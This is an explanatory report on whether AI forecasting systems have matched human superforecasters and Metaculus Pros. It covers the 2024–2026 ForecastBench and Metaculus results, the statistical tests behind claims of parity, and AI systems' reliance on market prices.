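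The freeze value is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, so a forecaster can do better by submitting the current market price. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the freeze value had one of 0.0843. A forecaster who always submitted the freeze value would therefore have an adjusted score of about 0.0076. Adding the pool average gives 0.0845, or a Brier Index of 70.9. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard had a market score at or below that level, and the superforecasters were 4.7 points above it.

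The institute runs its own test models on the same questions with and without the market price (the freeze value). By Dominus's calculation, their median market score is 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Even with the price, the models do worse than they would by copying it unchanged, so their own reasoning makes the forecast less accurate on average.

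Dominus then tested whether any entry with at least 50 resolved market questions beat the market. The 527 such entries included the superforecaster median and many variants of the same models. If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would still appear to beat it by chance at the usual 95% confidence level. After a standard correction for testing so many entries at once, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

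The superforecaster median and a system from the company Cassi came closest. Each would pass if it were the only one tested, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004 respectively. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a good argument in the superforecasters' case, because the institute chose them as its human benchmark before any of the questions resolved. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out in July for leading the same market ranking that Dominus later tested.

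The test was also stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. According to the summary, no entry beat the price it was shown, but the adjusted score uses the price from the due date, which is later and more accurate. The superforecasters' advantage would probably be larger against the older price. With only 57 questions, the evidence that they beat the market is reasonable but far from conclusive, and failing the corrected test does not show that they added nothing.

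Murphy reached a similar result with a different method. He built a baseline forecaster without any AI, which used the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions, and compared it with leading AI systems on 400 questions from autumn 2025. Neither Cassi's system nor xAI's Grok 4.20 was significantly better than the baseline overall. Murphy's own AI system was significantly better in a backtest, mainly because of its forecasts on dataset questions. On market questions, its lead over the market price could have been due to chance.

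But a close match with the market price does not prove that an AI system copied it. About half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where an independent forecaster would often give nearly the same answer. The superforecasters also saw the freeze values, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A client who wants the best available probability may not care whether it came from a market. But on a question that no market covers, an AI system that depends on prices could be much less accurate than its ranking suggests.

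### A human bar from 2024

Good Judgment mainly objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with one set of human forecasts from July 2024. In *Not So Fast*, the company describes the superforecasters as "working largely alone, with minimal updating", and its April article says they "did not work in teams". The company has a commercial interest in the superforecasters' lead, but readers can check its complaint against Karger and colleagues' description of the round.

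The April version is wrong, because the superforecasters spent roughly half of the nine days in a group stage where they could discuss their reasoning with each other. The later wording is more defensible, since a few days of discussion spread over 200 questions is much less than the elite teams of the Good Judgment Project had, with a whole season to work together. Good Judgment says that even a basic client commission involves at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in the 2024 round, plus people assigned to challenge the forecast. The benchmark's human baseline may therefore be weaker than what superforecasters can achieve under good conditions, though nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

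The 2024 round of ForecastBench recorded only the forecasts that the superforecasters held on the due date. AI systems likewise submit one forecast per date and cannot revise it later. The comparison is therefore limited to accuracy at a single moment, and it cannot be used to measure whether people or machines would gain more from months of revisions.

The age of the superforecasters' forecasts causes more problems. AI developers now know the templates and sources of the dataset questions and can train for them, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time in 2024. Such training can make a system better at predicting real values, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of question, and dataset questions make up half of the overall score. The correction used to compare results from different years also has to span a longer period. For dataset questions, it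 relies on a growing number of intermediate models. For market questions, it assumes that prices are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If markets have become more accurate, today's AI systems face a harder test than the superforecasters did, and the correction understates their performance.

When the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, it acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison relies on "a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". It planned to collect new human forecasts that autumn.

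## Have AI systems matched superforecasters since?

By July 2026, the leading AI systems scored so close to the superforecaster median on ForecastBench that the difference was not statistically significant. Metaculus's live contests between AI systems and its Pro forecasters ended almost level in spring and summer 2026. Humans kept a slight overall lead on both ForecastBench and Metaculus. By early December, the Forecasting Research Institute had not published any results from its planned autumn round of human forecasts, so ForecastBench was still comparing AI systems with human forecasts from 2024.

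### ForecastBench from October 2025 to August 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The 0.020 gap was smaller than the 0.030 improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd. The institute had run the AI models itself, with simple prompts and no access to news, so there was obvious room for outside developers to do better. That month, the institute opened the tournament board to outside developers.

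By January 2026, two outside entries shared second place, an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from the company Cassi. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put them 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The gap had narrowed only slightly since October. It is a better measure of progress than the raw scores, because the scale shifts as new questions resolve. Grok's score of 0.102 looks no better than GPT-4.5's in October, but the superforecasters' score had also risen, to about 0.085.

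xAI gave Grok the question, web search and a tool for running code, and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi's system has more steps. It breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in that run) then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and settles on a final probability. On market questions, if that probability is far from the market price, a model reviews it and may adjust it. This last step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap that remained between it and the superforecasters, so its high rank depended partly on market prices.

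Superforecasters still led on both types of question in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute says AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May. According to Dominus, Cassi first took the lead on market questions on 29 June, and on 16 July the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. The institute considered the market result especially significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

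Even then, no system had taken first place overall. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the table that the institute posted with its announcement, and the superforecaster median is still in the top row. Cassi's lead on market questions was too small to make up for its deficit on dataset questions. On the preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, with three from the company Torchcast at the top. The institute expected many of the 17 to stay ahead on dataset questions when they reached the main board.

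### How much does "statistically indistinguishable" prove?

The institute tested whether each system could be as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability that, if the two were equally accurate, chance would give the superforecasters at least as large a lead as they had. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually accept a difference as real only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the institute could not conclude that any of these systems was less accurate than the superforecasters.

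Being statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters does not make these entries equal to them. A superforecaster and an average member of the public would probably be statistically indistinguishable too if they answered only five questions each. The p-value for Google DeepMind's entry means that two equally skilled forecasters would produce a gap that large only about one time in seven, which is weak evidence that the entry was still behind. Cassi's result is much closer to what equal skill would produce.

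Cassi's lead on market questions is just as uncertain. By Dominus's figures for August, Cassi's average error was 0.0220 lower than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters' average error was 0.0173 lower than the market's, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The intervals mostly overlap, and the superforecasters' is based on 57 questions. On the published scale, Cassi led by one point, 76.6 to 75.6. The institute called its results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

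To show that two forecasters are equally good, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference to ignore. They would then need enough questions for the whole confidence interval around the measured difference to fall within that margin. The institute's announcement does not report such a test.

Because the leaderboard has so many entries, whichever system is at the top is also likely to have benefited from luck. A respondent to one of the institute's surveys had warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Luck is a less convincing explanation for the leading systems' results as a group, since systems from three companies had come close to the superforecasters by July.

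### Did anyone expect parity this soon?

On a 2025 podcast, Nate Silver guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two. Bastani and colleagues sided with Cowen that October. They estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year and projected that, if that rate held, they would match the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Their January update also projected November 2026.

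The update also projected parity in June 2026 for dataset questions and in August for market questions. AI systems reached both a little early. The projected date for overall parity was later than either, probably because a system has to do well on both types of question to match superforecasters overall, and the best model on one type was not the best on the other. In October, for instance, o3 led the models on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 led on market questions.

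The July announcement was that the gap between AI systems and superforecasters was too small to detect. This is an easier standard to meet than the one in the overall projection, which was for when the trend in AI scores would reach the superforecasters' score, so the announcement doesn't mean that the projection came true four months early.

Superforecasters expected to keep their lead for longer. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, their median date for AI to beat their ForecastBench score was 2028. AI experts and other specialists said 2030, and the public said 2033. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' employer, objected to the institute's description of them as the most bullish group. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many who gave early dates also thought an AI win would mean little, because the benchmark has so many questions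 about weather, sport and finance. Another superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI".

Superforecasters gave the earliest date of the three groups on ForecastBench, and this relative optimism about AI was unusual. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. The superforecasters' ForecastBench date may still prove too late, although in July they still held the overall lead they had been asked about.

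### Metaculus Pros against bots

Metaculus's contests avoid two of ForecastBench's main problems. The Pros and the AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, answer the same questions in the same season, so their scores don't need to be corrected for differences in difficulty across several years. Metaculus also hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. But bots that match the Pros might not match Good Judgment's superforecasters.

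In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. Metaculus chose those ten by their results on questions the Pros had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

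The head-to-head score is based on logarithms. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for what actually happened, divided by the Pro team's. Suppose an event happens after the Pros have given it 80%. If the bots said 79%, they score about −1.25, and if they said 65%, they score about −20. These are close to the bot team's average results in spring 2026 and in the second quarter of 2025:

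| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer season, and the interval in the last row is calculated from it. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is less precise evidence of a draw. The change between the two seasons was far too small to count as progress (p = 0.784).

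The bots showed no clear improvement across the first four seasons, and the Pros led decisively in the second quarter of 2025 (p = 0.00001). That lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had led every contest "by a large margin", but Metaculus had not yet published the spring results.

The table also shows why an interval that includes zero is not enough to call a result a draw. The late 2024 interval includes zero, yet the bots trailed by 8.9 points and could easily have been 15 points worse. In spring 2026, the whole interval lay within five points of zero. If the Pros gave 80% to something that happened, a five-point deficit would mean the bots gave it about 76%. Someone who considers that difference trivial can fairly call the spring result a draw. Metaculus is more cautious and says it does not have enough data to conclude that the true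 difference is zero.

In spring, the Pros' forecasts were closer to the outcome on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus found that the bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on questions that asked for a number. There were only nine multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, so this pattern could be due to chance.

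Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team results suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. Against the Pro team, the best single bot of the spring scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowered the team's score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

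Most of the systems that matched top human forecasters were specialised. Metaculus also runs its own bots, which give a standard model a simple prompt and a summary of the news. One won the bot contest in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. In July, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, noted that standard models were approaching the Metaculus crowd's accuracy but still far behind the Pros. Alexander now puts them about six months behind the specialised systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026.

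Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament. The forecasting company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, before the summer Cup had ended, a bot named laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Alexander cites a 16 September report on the Cup in *The Economist* as evidence that AI now equals or beats the best humans. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, is more cautious and compares such placings to exhibition results. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

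### Interest rates and conditional questions

ForecastBench and Metaculus mostly test whether a system can predict events, and are less useful for testing whether its forecasts add information to the market's. The Financial Times looked at this by comparing an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary of the test, a backtest with controls against leakage, the AI system did as well as the market but no better. The system's explanations suggest this was because it drew on market data. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

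Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is the rate cut of September 2025, to which they gave 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. They were right, but one such success improves their score very little relative to the market's. If the market said 92%, its Brier score for that decision was 0.0064 and the superforecasters' was 0. Had the Fed not cut rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85, and that difference would have canceled the gain from 24 successes. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% therefore improves the average score only if the event happens more than 96% of the time. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test covered about fourteen decisions, too few to tell whether the superforecasters' extra confidence reflected skill.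 Good Judgment, which sells such forecasts, says that AI has not equaled its superforecasters in its client work either, but admits that the sample is small.

AI systems have a clearer weakness on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens first, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Governments and companies often need these forecasts to compare their options. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand what was being asked. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and the institute was preparing a new test.

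Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that a recession in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. This might be because an economy already in trouble turns voters against a Republican president, in which case the Democrats' victory would be a sign of the recession, not its cause. Nobody can rerun the election to find out, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.
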